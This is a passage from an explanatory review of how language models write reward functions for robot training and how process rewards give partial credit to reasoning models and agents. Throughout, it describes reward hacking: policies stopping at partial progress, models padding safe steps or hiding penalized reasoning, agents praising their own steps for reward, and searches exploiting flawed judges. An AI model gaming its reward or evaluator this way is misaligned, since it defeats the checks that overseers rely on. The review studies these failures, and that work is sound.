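          + 0.3 * exp(-10 * gap)
          - 0.2 * penalty
```

The exponential turns an error into a reward between 0 and 1. Changing 20 to 30 lowers the turning term for the same error. At an error of 0.1, it falls from 0.14 to 0.05 before weighting. The old gap term had the wrong sign, so it gave the hand a larger reward for keeping its fingers away from the object. The new one is largest when a fingertip reaches the object.

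The spin penalty is new, and it is also wrong. It is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object turns faster, from 0.12 at a spin of 0.6 to about 0.001 at a spin of 1.5. In the code it is a penalty on angular velocity, but it barely penalizes fast spinning. Nothing in the loop checks whether a term does what it should. The loop keeps a candidate if its policy scores well on F, and a nearly useless penalty may do no harm.

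### Results on 29 tasks

Nine of the tasks came from a standard benchmark with four-legged and two-legged robots, a quadcopter, an arm and robot hands. The other 20 used a pair of five-fingered hands for jobs such as passing an object from one hand to the other or turning a cup. The researchers who designed the tasks in both benchmarks had also written dense rewards for them.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In their breakdown, it matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in the first group and on 15 of the 20 hand tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure appears to include ties. However, engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the human rewards, which gave the experts an advantage.

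GPT-4's first attempts were worse than the experts' rewards, and the gains came from revision. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than one round of 32. When GPT-4 received only F, without the training summary, the average score on the nine benchmark tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for robots with many joints.

Ma and colleagues also compared the generated rewards with human-written ones. Most correlated only weakly with the human rewards, especially on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still trained much better policies than the human rewards did, which suggests that the search can find rewards an expert would not have tried.

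The most striking skill was spinning a pen in a simulated hand, which nobody had managed with a hand-written reward. People chose the two stages of training for this skill. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practiced the spinning sequence with the same reward. A policy trained on the sequence from the start could not complete a single spin.

### The success measure

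Eureka needs a simulator, a task description and F, and people supplied all three. The simulator includes the environment shaping that Park and colleagues described, and GPT-4 sees its source code, which lists useful quantities such as fingertip positions. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, the results improved on every task they tried, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at naming the relevant quantities but less good at combining them.

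F is the hardest of the three to do without, because the program needs a measure outside the candidate reward functions to tell which policy did better. It cannot compare candidates by the reward their policies earn, since each candidate has its own scale, and one that returned 1,000 at every step would always win.

The amount of information F gives also matters. On the hand tasks, F was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so if every policy in a round fails, all 16 score 0 and can't be ranked. On the other benchmark tasks, F was often more detailed. For a four-legged robot called Ant, it was forward speed, which shows partial progress.

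The "arbitrary objective" in the proposal therefore has to be one that a program can score. A program can check whether a cup has rotated by 180 degrees, but there is no obvious formula for running naturally. For such goals, Ma and colleagues had a person watch the trained policy and write the feedback in place of the automatic summary. They trained a simulated humanoid to run this way, then showed 20 people videos of it and of the runner selected using F. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it was slower. F was close to what people wanted but not the same, and correcting for the difference required a person in every round.

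### A robot that did not move

Eureka also assumes that the robot will work in the simulator where it trained. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy trained with a plain Eureka reward on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The robot was supposed to walk at 2 m/s along a 5-meter track, but its forward speed was 0.0 m/s.

A simulated robot can often raise its score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to favor rewards with no penalty for doing so, and real motors cannot follow. The repair had four steps:

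1. The prompt asks GPT-4 to include terms for safety, such as stability and smooth motion, and Eureka runs as before.
2. The program tests the resulting policy in simulation while changing one physical property at a time, such as friction. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still works.
3. GPT-4 reads these limits, then chooses which properties to vary during training and over what range. It writes 16 such settings.
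4. The program trains new policies with each setting, so that they learn to cope with a range of physical conditions. Roboticists call this domain randomization.

The results on the real robot were:

| Reward and randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka reward, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safety-prompted reward, no randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
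| Safety-prompted reward, human ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Safety-prompted reward, full workable ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Safety-prompted reward, GPT-4's ranges (average of 16) | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Safety-prompted reward, GPT-4's ranges (best of 16) | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Safety-prompted reward, GPT-4's ranges without the limits from step 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The safety instruction raised the robot's speed from zero to 1.21 m/s, and randomization added the rest of the gain. GPT-4's ranges worked better than the full workable ranges, apparently because GPT-4 ruled out irrelevant conditions. For instance, it chose the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task did not involve bouncing. Without the limits from step 2, 15 of its 16 settings produced jerky, dangerous movement that often tripped the motors' safety cut-off.

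Ma and colleagues could not tell from simulation which of the 16 settings was best, so they tried them all on the robot. This makes the average of 1.66 a fairer comparison with the human design than the best result. On a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the average setting rotated the cube further than the human design but dropped it sooner. The same method also produced a policy for walking on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had a working setup to start from. The policy kept the Go1 walking on the ball for about 15 seconds on average in the lab, with a person holding a strap in case it fell.

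The repair took little human effort, but someone had to know that a simulator lets robots overstrain their motors. Eureka could not have learned this by itself, because F was computed in the same simulator.

### Better searches on the same budget

Several systems published between August and November 2026 keep Eureka's loop but change how the search uses its past attempts. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E* that Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before. If one round goes badly, the next starts from a worse reward, and the earlier good one is lost.

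The R2E system keeps the five best rewards and gives the language model three roles. An "explorer" proposes unusual rewards, a "guardian" makes small, stabilizing changes to the current best one, and an "evolver" combines two good ones. The explorer proposes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the last. On a task where a hand turns an object, the explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and the guardian's 18.8, so exploring leads to many failed training runs.

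Every method used the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and the same budget of 80 candidates. On a scale where a sparse reward scores 0 and the expert's reward scores 1, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46 across six of the benchmark tasks. Most of that gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the expert reward did so badly that R2E's perfect score counts as more than 8. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 and 1.13. R2E also had the highest success rate on all eight two-handed tasks.

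More training still helps, but by less and less:

| Candidates trained | Ant (speed score) | Hand turning an object (score) | Two-handed pen task (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |
| 112 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |

Chang and colleagues also describe a two-handed lifting task on which every candidate reward function in the first round scored zero. Later rounds started from these failed rewards and solved the task. The search can therefore sometimes succeed even when the success measure can't rank the first candidates, as long as the language model can work out from the failures what to try next.

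*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores parts of rewards instead of whole ones. Each part is a short piece of code with a name and a description, and a reward is a weighted sum of parts. In each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite parts. The weights depend partly on the model's assessment and partly on how closely each part's value correlated with the success measure in earlier training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the program goes back to the previous collection of parts.

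MLREF took 81 training runs per task, compared with 80 for Eureka. Averaged over seven single-robot tasks, it scored 3.29 on the same kind of scale, compared with 2.63 for the best competitor and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten two-handed tasks, its average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka. Results varied widely between tasks. MLREF had the best result on only two of the ten two-handed tasks, and on one single-hand task it scored 11.8 to Eureka's 17.1. It succeeded at stacking blocks only 31% of the time, though that was more than double Eureka's rate.

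Some of the progress since 2023 comes from better language models. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, performance on three test tasks fell to 41% of the full system's. Removing the stored parts instead reduced it to 73%.

### Reward up, success down

These rewards don't have to take the safe, potential-based form, so a mistake in the code can change which behavior is best. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a potential instead. In a single exchange, the model splits a task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes code that computes from the robot's state which step the robot is on and how much of the task it has completed. The robot receives a potential-based reward, with this progress score as the potential, plus a bonus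 for success.

The method does no search over candidates, so the only computation it needs is for training the final policy. On one benchmark, training five policies at once took about an hour per task on a server with four consumer graphics cards. On another, training took between one and ten hours. In two difficult tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the method nearly always succeeded, while the competing methods, which did not include Eureka, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

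Zhang and colleagues then gave the progress score to the robot directly as its reward. The success rate rose at first and later fell, while the reward kept going up. A policy can get a high reward in this setup by making partial progress and stopping there, like the soccer robot that stayed beside the ball.

This is the clearest case of reward hacking in generated reward code, but it doesn't show how often such hacking happens. Studies of these systems mostly measure how good the selected policy is. A search like Eureka's also hides many of the failures, because a candidate whose policy earns reward without succeeding gets a low F and is discarded. This filtering doesn't protect against policies that exploit F itself, as probably happened with the Go1's motors.

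### Goals without a formula

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to remove F from the search. It starts from the observation that people can often recognize a behavior more easily than they can define it. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot may instead pull itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward.

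After each training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro watches video of the robot and describes how its movement differs from the request. ROOT stores every attempt in a tree that links each reward to the one it revised and to the robot's resulting behavior. Three copies of a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) propose a change, criticize it and settle on a plan. They can return to any earlier reward if a later revision made things worse. Finally, ROOT compares the written descriptions and picks the policy that seems to match the request best.

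To check the results, Sadikoglu and colleagues wrote formulas that score each gait, mostly from the timing of the robot's steps. The search did not see these scores:

| Requested behavior | Eureka | Best of four other methods | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot (four-legged robot) | 79.6% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Pace (four-legged robot) | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Canter (four-legged robot) | 0.8% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
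| Sideways crab crawl (Ant) | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| Spider creep (Ant) | 1.0% | 54.4% | 35.5% |

ROOT was the only method that did reasonably well on all five, though it was first on only two. On the crab crawl and the canter, it used less training compute than Eureka but made more calls to language models. Each candidate took 20 to 98 million simulated steps, depending on the task. Removing the stored history lowered average accuracy on the last three behaviors from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 2%. The trotting policy also worked on a real Unitree Go2, where it stepped more regularly than the manufacturer's controller.

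Replacing F with a video model adds another source of error, because the video model can misjudge a policy. In the final comparison, three other video models rated each policy from 1 to 5, and they gave 3.94 to a policy whose trotting accuracy was 0.0%. People preferred ROOT to the other methods in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, so its advantage was very small at the low end.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey this problem for programs that control or train robots. Software usually comes with tests that are easy to run, but somebody has to build a test for a physical task. In one benchmark of robot failures that they cite, the best of 13 judges based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. In another analysis, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success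 test that contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction did not mention.

A search makes such errors worse, because it picks winners from many attempts. Suppose 4 of 80 candidates really succeed and the judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures. It would accept about 3 successes and 17 failures, so only about 15% of the accepted candidates would be real successes. A search that keeps optimizing against the same judge could do even worse, by finding behaviors that the judge wrongly accepts.

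### Drawing the motion first

Stronger language models have not made Eureka's approach work for every kind of behavior. In a robot-design study, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, gave GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, 19 tasks on four robots. GPT-6 Astra had designed two of the robots itself. The tasks included walking, waving and a handstand, and 57 people rated the results:

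| Method | Go2 | MicroDuck | Ostrich | Gorilla | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka-style reward revision | 2.79 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 2.10 |
| Fixed reference motion | 3.93 | 3.30 | 4.04 | 3.14 | 3.60 |
| RoboForge (revises motion and reward) | 4.10 | 4.03 | 3.99 | 3.77 | 3.97 |

In the second and third methods, GPT-6 Astra first writes a complete movement for the robot, and the policy earns reward for following it. RoboForge then checks how the trained policy behaves and can change the movement, the reward or both. It trains at most three policies per task, instead of the 80 in the searches above. When its robots walked, their feet slipped at 1.3 cm/s on average, compared with 12.1 cm/s for the Eureka-style method.

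Li and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra solve the tasks by any method, with the same training tools but no instructions about reference motions. It wrote reference motions for 16 of the 19 tasks and revised them in seven. The resulting policies were rated 3.61, well above the Eureka-style method.

A language model can also do without a reward function. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code writes the program that controls a robot arm, looks at images of each failed attempt and rewrites the program. Each revision needs one attempt instead of a full training run. The method solved two simulated tasks every time and a third, stacking, 91% of the time. Kumar expects it to fall short of reinforcement learning on tasks that benefit from large amounts of training.

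Reference motions and hand-written controllers both rely on the model producing at least a rough solution. RoboForge can correct a bad one. When asked for a high-stepping walk, it first lifted two feet at a time, and the robot's hind legs kept collapsing. It then switched to lifting one foot at a time and shifting the body's weight, a gait that nobody had asked for. But a policy that earns its reward by following a motion the model wrote will stay close to that motion.

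## Partial credit for language models on long problems

Eureka could write rewards for robots because a simulator tracks every joint and object. A language model working on a mathematics problem produces only text, and often the final answer is the only part a program can check. Developers have therefore relied heavily on sparse rewards to train reasoning models. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program checks the answers. Training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every solution fails, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

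A process reward gives a model partial credit for an intermediate step of its reasoning or actions, but it requires a way to decide which steps deserve credit.

### Correct steps and useful steps

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They then trained a second model to predict these marks, so that it could score the steps of new solutions. Few teams could afford this much human guidance, and each new subject would need new labels.

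Rewarding each step for being correct is also a mistake. Suppose every correct step earns 1, and a problem takes four steps to solve. A model that solves it earns 4, while one that works out twelve true but irrelevant facts without reaching the answer earns 12. Penalties for mistakes don't fix this, because restating the problem is always correct, while an attempt at the hard part often goes wrong. The model does best by writing many safe steps, much as the soccer robot did best by touching the ball. Scoring written reasoning has another risk, since a model under a penalty can learn to leave the penalized step out of its text.

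A useful step raises the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, credit Amrith Setlur and colleagues with defining a process reward in 2024 as the change in that probability. A true but irrelevant calculation doesn't change the probability, so it earns nothing. The probability is a value function, so this reward has the same form as the safe shaping rewards in the 1999 theorem and has the same problem that the value is hard to estimate.

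Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, estimates the value of each step in a solution by having a model write several continuations from that step and counting how many reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step 3 and only 2 of 8 after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. Nobody has to label the steps. But a 20-step solution needs 160 continuations at eight per step, and the estimates fail on problems the model can hardly solve. If the model gets each step right half the time, a continuation from ten steps before the end succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. All eight continuations will nearly always fail, so good and bad steps get the same estimate of zero.

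PRIME (2025) scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution without generating continuations. It trains a copy of the model on whole solutions labeled only right or wrong, raising the probability of right solutions and lowering that of wrong ones. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the copy's probability for that token and the original's. A token with a probability of 0.30 in the original and 0.45 in the copy gets about 0.41, and one that drops from 0.30 to 0.15 gets about −0.69. These rewards add up to the score of the whole solution, so the method effectively divides one outcome among the tokens. It still needs some correct solutions before it has any credit to divide.

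### Reasoning points

In September 2026, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, proposed a way to give partial credit even when every solution fails. It takes the guidance from one correct solution per problem, which they call a reference:

1. A language model reads the reference solution and lists its reasoning points, usually 6 to 12. A reasoning point is a result that later steps can use without repeating how it was found. The last one is the answer.
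2. A language model also records which points depend on which others.
3. The model in training writes its own solution, and the program divides it into segments. In a task with turns, each turn is a segment. Otherwise the program cuts the length limit into four equal parts.
4. After each segment, a third model, the judge, reads everything written so far and counts the reference points that the solution has reached. This count is φ.
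5. Each segment earns the increase in φ.

The question in one problem is how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest, and the relevant facts are mixed with others about owls, koalas and kangaroos. According to the reference, Pine Ridge has 4 eagles, Beverly Forest has 4 more eagles than Pine Ridge, and Beverly Forest has no other adult animals, so the answer is 8. A segment that correctly calculates the number of owls in Cedar Valley gets no credit, because no reference point includes that number.

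The choice of points determines how closely the model has to follow the reference. The method would be close to plain imitation if every token of the reference were a point, and it would use only the sparse reward if the answer were the only point.

Counting points can score an unfinished solution above a correct one. Suppose a reference has ten points. A solution that reaches nine of them but not the answer earns 9, while one that finds the answer by a completely different route earns 1. Fu and colleagues correct this with a rule called shortcutting, which also counts a point as reached once the solution has reached every point that depends on it. Since every point leads to the answer, a solution that reaches the answer earns all 10 by any route.

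The rule gives this credit only at the end. Until then, a solution that takes a different route from the reference earns little or nothing, so the reward still favors the reference's route while the model is learning.

### The optimality proof and its assumption

Fu and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, the best policies for this reward are the best policies for the sparse reward. The argument has three steps:

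1. The segment rewards telescope, and φ starts at zero, so a whole solution earns the final value of φ.
2. With n points, φ is never above n. Because of shortcutting, it equals n exactly when the solution has reached the answer.
3. Assume that some policy reaches the answer almost surely, meaning with probability 1. That policy earns n on average, and any policy that sometimes fails earns less. So the policies with the highest reward are exactly those that always reach the answer, and the sparse reward also ranks these highest.

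Safe shaping removes all the partial credit at the end of an episode. Fu and colleagues need the assumption because they let failed solutions keep partial credit.

The conclusion can fail if no policy always succeeds. Suppose again that there are ten points, and the model can choose between two approaches. One finds the answer 30% of the time and otherwise reaches one point. The other always reaches six points but never finds the answer.

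- Under the sparse reward, the bold approach earns 0.3 and the careful one earns 0.
- Under the point reward, the bold approach earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 and the careful one earns 6.

The reward now favors the approach that never solves the problem. In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues also added the outcome reward, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a correct answer earned an extra 10, the bold approach would total 6.7 and win. But if it succeeded only 20% of the time, it would total 4.8 and lose.

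This case is common because models train with a limit on how much they can write. Fu and colleagues distinguish three situations. With a very short limit, the model cannot finish, so the best behavior is to collect as many points as possible. With a medium limit, it has an incentive to guess early. Finishing the task is the best behavior only with a long limit, as in the proof. They place their arithmetic tasks in the third situation and their real mathematics problems in the first two, so the guarantee does not cover the real mathematics problems, which matter most.

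The proof also assumes that the dependency graph and the judge are right. The instructions for building the graph tell the language model not to let a final answer replace specific derivations. In their example, applying the rules one after another earns a correct answer only nine of ten points, so a solution by another route could score slightly lower than one that follows the reference. The judge is told to check whether a result appears in the text, even if the reasoning that led to it was wrong. A model could therefore learn to list plausible intermediate values, some of which might match.

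### Signal and noise

The point reward should also make learning faster, and Fu and colleagues calculated by how much. Training changes the model in a direction estimated from a sample of attempts. The signal is the average direction, and the noise is how much the estimate varies between attempts. Averaging N attempts multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √N, so when the ratio for a single attempt is small, training needs many attempts to estimate the direction reliably.

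Their theorem covers a task with n points. Once the model has reached everything a point depends on, it reaches that point with probability p, independently of the others. For p = 0.5 and n = 20, ignoring constants, the ratios are:

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | p = 0.5, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | p^(n/2) | 0.001 |
| Partial credit for the whole attempt | 1/√n | 0.22 |
| Credit per segment, each point needs the one before | does not shrink as n grows | 0.7 |
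| Credit per segment, all points independent | grows with √n | 4.5 |

Bringing the ratio up to 1 takes about 1/ratio² attempts. That is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, for the sparse reward, as in the 20-step task at the start, and 20 for whole-attempt partial credit.

Whole-attempt credit is noisier than segment credit because it rewards good and bad steps alike. An attempt that earns 10 of 20 independent points gets a reward of 0.5, and training applies that reward to all the text, including the ten parts that failed, whereas segment credit rewards only the ten that worked. Segment credit helps less when each point depends on the one before. Half of all attempts fail at the first step and so provide no information about the later ones, which means the model has to learn the steps in order.

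These figures depend on how the points are connected. If many points depend on one unlikely early result, they are earned or missed together, and the estimates get noisier. In the worst case that Fu and colleagues constructed, the ratio falls to about √(log n)/n for whole-attempt credit, or 0.09 for 20 points, and to 1/√n for segment credit. Even then, both ratios are far above the one for the sparse reward.

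### Results on arithmetic and contest problems

Fu and colleagues first tested two tasks in which a program could check every point exactly. One was a series of independent number puzzles, and the other was a sequence of operations on a matrix, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Small versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, learned both tasks faster with segment rewards than with sparse ones. The gap widened as the tasks got longer, but more slowly on the matrix task, as the theorem predicts.

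The next test used GSM-Infinite, a generator of word problems like the one about Beverly Forest. Each problem needs a chosen number of operations, and 60% of the connections between its quantities are distractions. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 400 million tokens under each reward. The table gives the share of problems it then solved:

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
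|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Sparse | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Logically correct steps | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Likelihood of the reference solution | 0.828 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| Points, whole solution | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Points, per segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

At 8 operations, segment credit did no better than the sparse reward, though whole-solution credit helped a little. The sparse reward worked at this length because the model often succeeded. At 16 operations, the sparse reward barely improved the model, while segment credit raised the success rate to 0.415. At 24 operations, segment credit doubled the sparse reward's score, but the model still failed four problems in five.

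In the third row, the model earned a reward for logically sound segments, as scored by a judge, on top of the outcome reward. At 8 operations, adding this reward cut the score from 0.684 to 0.329. Rewarding correct steps may not explain the whole drop, because the judge saw each segment without the text before it and so probably scored less reliably.

The gain at 24 operations depends on training details. Without the added outcome reward, the score fell from 0.191 to 0.063, close to the untrained model's. The outcome reward teaches the model to finish within the length limit and to write its answer in the required format. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, lowered the score to 0.071.

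On contest mathematics, the gains were small or absent. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on 2,287 problems, with reference solutions from Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Test | No training | Sparse reward | Point matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems from the same collection | 41.6% | 44.1% | 45.9% |
| AIME 2025 (US high-school contest) | 51.0% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| HMMT 2025 (Harvard–MIT contest) | 34.6% | 35.4% | 37.9% |

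On the AIME, point matching did worse than the sparse reward, though by less than one problem out of 30. With the sparse reward, the model had plenty of successes to learn from here, as it did with 8 operations.

Point matching helped most on problems that the model could not solve at all. Fu and colleagues collected 382 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had failed in all 16 of its attempts, but could sometimes finish when it saw the first ten paragraphs of the reference solution. They trained it with a limit of 4,096 tokens, at which the untrained model solved nothing, and then tested it with four times that length:

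| Training | Single attempts that succeeded | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Sparse reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Logically correct steps | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Hints from the start of the reference | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching, no shortcutting | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The sparse reward had no effect because about 99.8% of its solutions carried no signal. With point matching, about 95% did. The 3.5% success rate is low, and the test apparently used the training problems with a higher token limit, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on new problems. Shortcutting helped in this run, but in a second run with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the version without it did about as well (4.1% of attempts against 3.9%).

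The model in that second run also began to guess early and stop. With the shorter limit, it solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that it had no reason to rush because it had no chance of finishing within that limit.

#### The reference solution

The method still relies on outside help because it needs one correct solution for every training problem. Gemini models wrote the solutions, listed the points and judged the attempts, so no person had to help with individual problems, but a stronger model had already solved each one. For a problem that neither people nor models have solved, there would be no points to match attempts against.

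Judging progress is easier to automate. Fu and colleagues checked φ without labels by giving the model increasing portions of the reference solution and letting it continue. If φ measures progress, the success rate should rise with it. Using this check to choose the judge's instructions raised the rank correlation between φ and the success rate from 0.768 with standard instructions to 0.856.

### Agents that search, shop and do chores

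Language-model agents face the same problem over longer sequences. An agent may make dozens of searches, clicks or tool calls before anyone checks the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents in *The Horizon Gap* and found that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers mostly respond by creating signals for each step, and several methods from 2026 do this without a reference solution.

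#### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

TRACE, the method of Tao and colleagues, needs only the correct final answer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would be to write that answer, given everything the agent has found so far. If a search finds a useful document, the answer becomes more likely, and the agent gets a reward for that search.

The program takes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is zero when the answer is certain and negative otherwise. It removes the minus sign and adds 0.1 to get a gap, d. A tool call that changes the gap from d to d′ earns a reward of log(d/d′). Suppose the gap starts at 5.1, a search brings it down to 4.1, and opening a document brings it down to 1.0. The search earns log(5.1/4.1), or 0.22, and opening the document earns log(4.1/1.0), or 1.41. The two add up to log(5.1/1.0), which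 depends only on where the agent started and finished, so extra searches that find nothing don't increase the total.

In this example the search should get more credit than 0.22, because the agent could not have opened the document without it. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next two calls, which here raises the search's credit to 0.75. The averaged rewards no longer telescope exactly, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. They add the averaged rewards, with a small weight, to the usual outcome reward.

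The TRACE experiments used two Qwen3 models, trained on invented questions about a fixed collection of documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that take long searches to answer, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after training with GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that used the open web, but an agent of the same size trained with a different pipeline scored 43.4% on one of them, against 12.9% for TRACE.

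The averaging matters a lot. The smaller model scored 30.0% with no step credit but 28.9% with the longest look-ahead Tao and colleagues tried, probably because the long look-ahead gave each call credit for unrelated later events. These comparisons come from single training runs. The method also needs a short answer. Many different patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of writing one particular patch would be a poor measure of progress. Tao and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

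#### Judging actions after a success

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called HCAPO. It tells the agent's own model that an attempt succeeded, then scores each action by how likely the model would be to take it with that knowledge. It divides each score by the average for the attempt. If four actions score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so the first gets twice the ordinary credit and the last gets a third of it.

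The theory behind this compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues use the average hindsight score over all the actions in the attempt instead of the probability without that knowledge. This average is easier to compute, but it is a different quantity, so an action could score well just because its wording is predictable.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 77.6% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the rate was 73.8% with HCAPO and 66.1% with GRPO. But HCAPO multiplies an attempt's reward by the hindsight score, so if an attempt fails and earns zero, every action in it gets zero hindsight credit.

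#### Predicting success

Another option is to train a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well ordinary critics do this for agents. From the same point in a task, they sampled several actions, continued each one several times and recorded which did best. The critic's ranking often matched these results near the end of the task, but far from the end it was close to chance. The early steps, which need credit most, therefore get the least reliable estimates.

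SCALE trains the critic to predict the probability of eventual success, in addition to the usual return. The method needs only a success-or-failure label for each attempt. An action that raises the predicted probability from 40% to 55% earns 0.15, plus a share of later changes in the prediction. SCALE replaces the last prediction with the real outcome.

Because early predictions are poor, SCALE also weights step credit by how reliable the predictions are. Suppose 40% of a batch's attempts succeed. Predicting 40% every time gives an average squared error of 0.24. If the critic's error is 0.12, half as large, it scores 0.5. A second score measures how closely the predictions vary with the real outcomes. If that is also 0.5, the step credit gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the critic does no better than the constant guess, the weight is zero.

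SCALE beat the strongest competing method by 2.9 percentage points on ALFWorld, 2.2 on a benchmark of science tasks and 4.1 on WebShop, using a 7-billion-parameter model. On a function-calling benchmark, it scored 51.75 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the trust weight lowered the score to 48.00. Removing the step credit but still training the critic to predict success lowered it to 46.25, well above the ordinary algorithm's 36.25. A good part of the gain therefore came from training the critic this way.

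#### Letting the agent grade itself

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Guide, a method in which the agent writes a short comment on its progress before each action. A positive comment earns a reward of 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. An agent could easily exploit this, because the same model writes the comments and collects the reward. On a 50-step chore, it would earn 5 for praising every step, compared with 1 for finishing the chore.

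Wang and colleagues limit the danger by varying the size of the reward during training. The comments earn no reward for the first 40 training steps. The reward then rises to full strength over ten steps, stays there for twenty, and fades to zero over the last ten, because it would otherwise bias the final policy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld was 83.6% under GRPO, 92.2% when the agent wrote comments but got no reward for them, and 95.3% with the reward. Most of the improvement came from the agent writing comments before it acted.

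*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge to score each action +1, 0 or −1 based on what happened next, such as a passing test, an error message or a user's complaint. These reactions come from outside the agent, so it can't simply award itself points. But a satisfied user or a passing test is only evidence about one step, and an agent can please the user at every step and still fail the task. In their survey, Chen and colleagues warn that if researchers train and evaluate agents with step-level signals that share the same idea of progress, the evaluation can miss faults that the training caused.

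#### Comparing the methods

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces another method, GACA, which trains no extra model. GACA combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, which it calculates by comparing attempts that passed through the same situation. Step credit counts for more when the agent had assigned its own response an unusually low probability, on the theory that such moments are often real decisions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GACA scored 96.88%, compared with 93.05% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the weights among the steps lowered the score to 88.54%, so it matters which steps get the extra weight.

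Four of these methods reported results for the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Source of the step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | the model's view after a success | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Self-Guide | the agent's own comments | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| SCALE | change in predicted success | 97.4% | 83.8% |
| GACA | comparison of similar situations | 98.2% | 83.6% |

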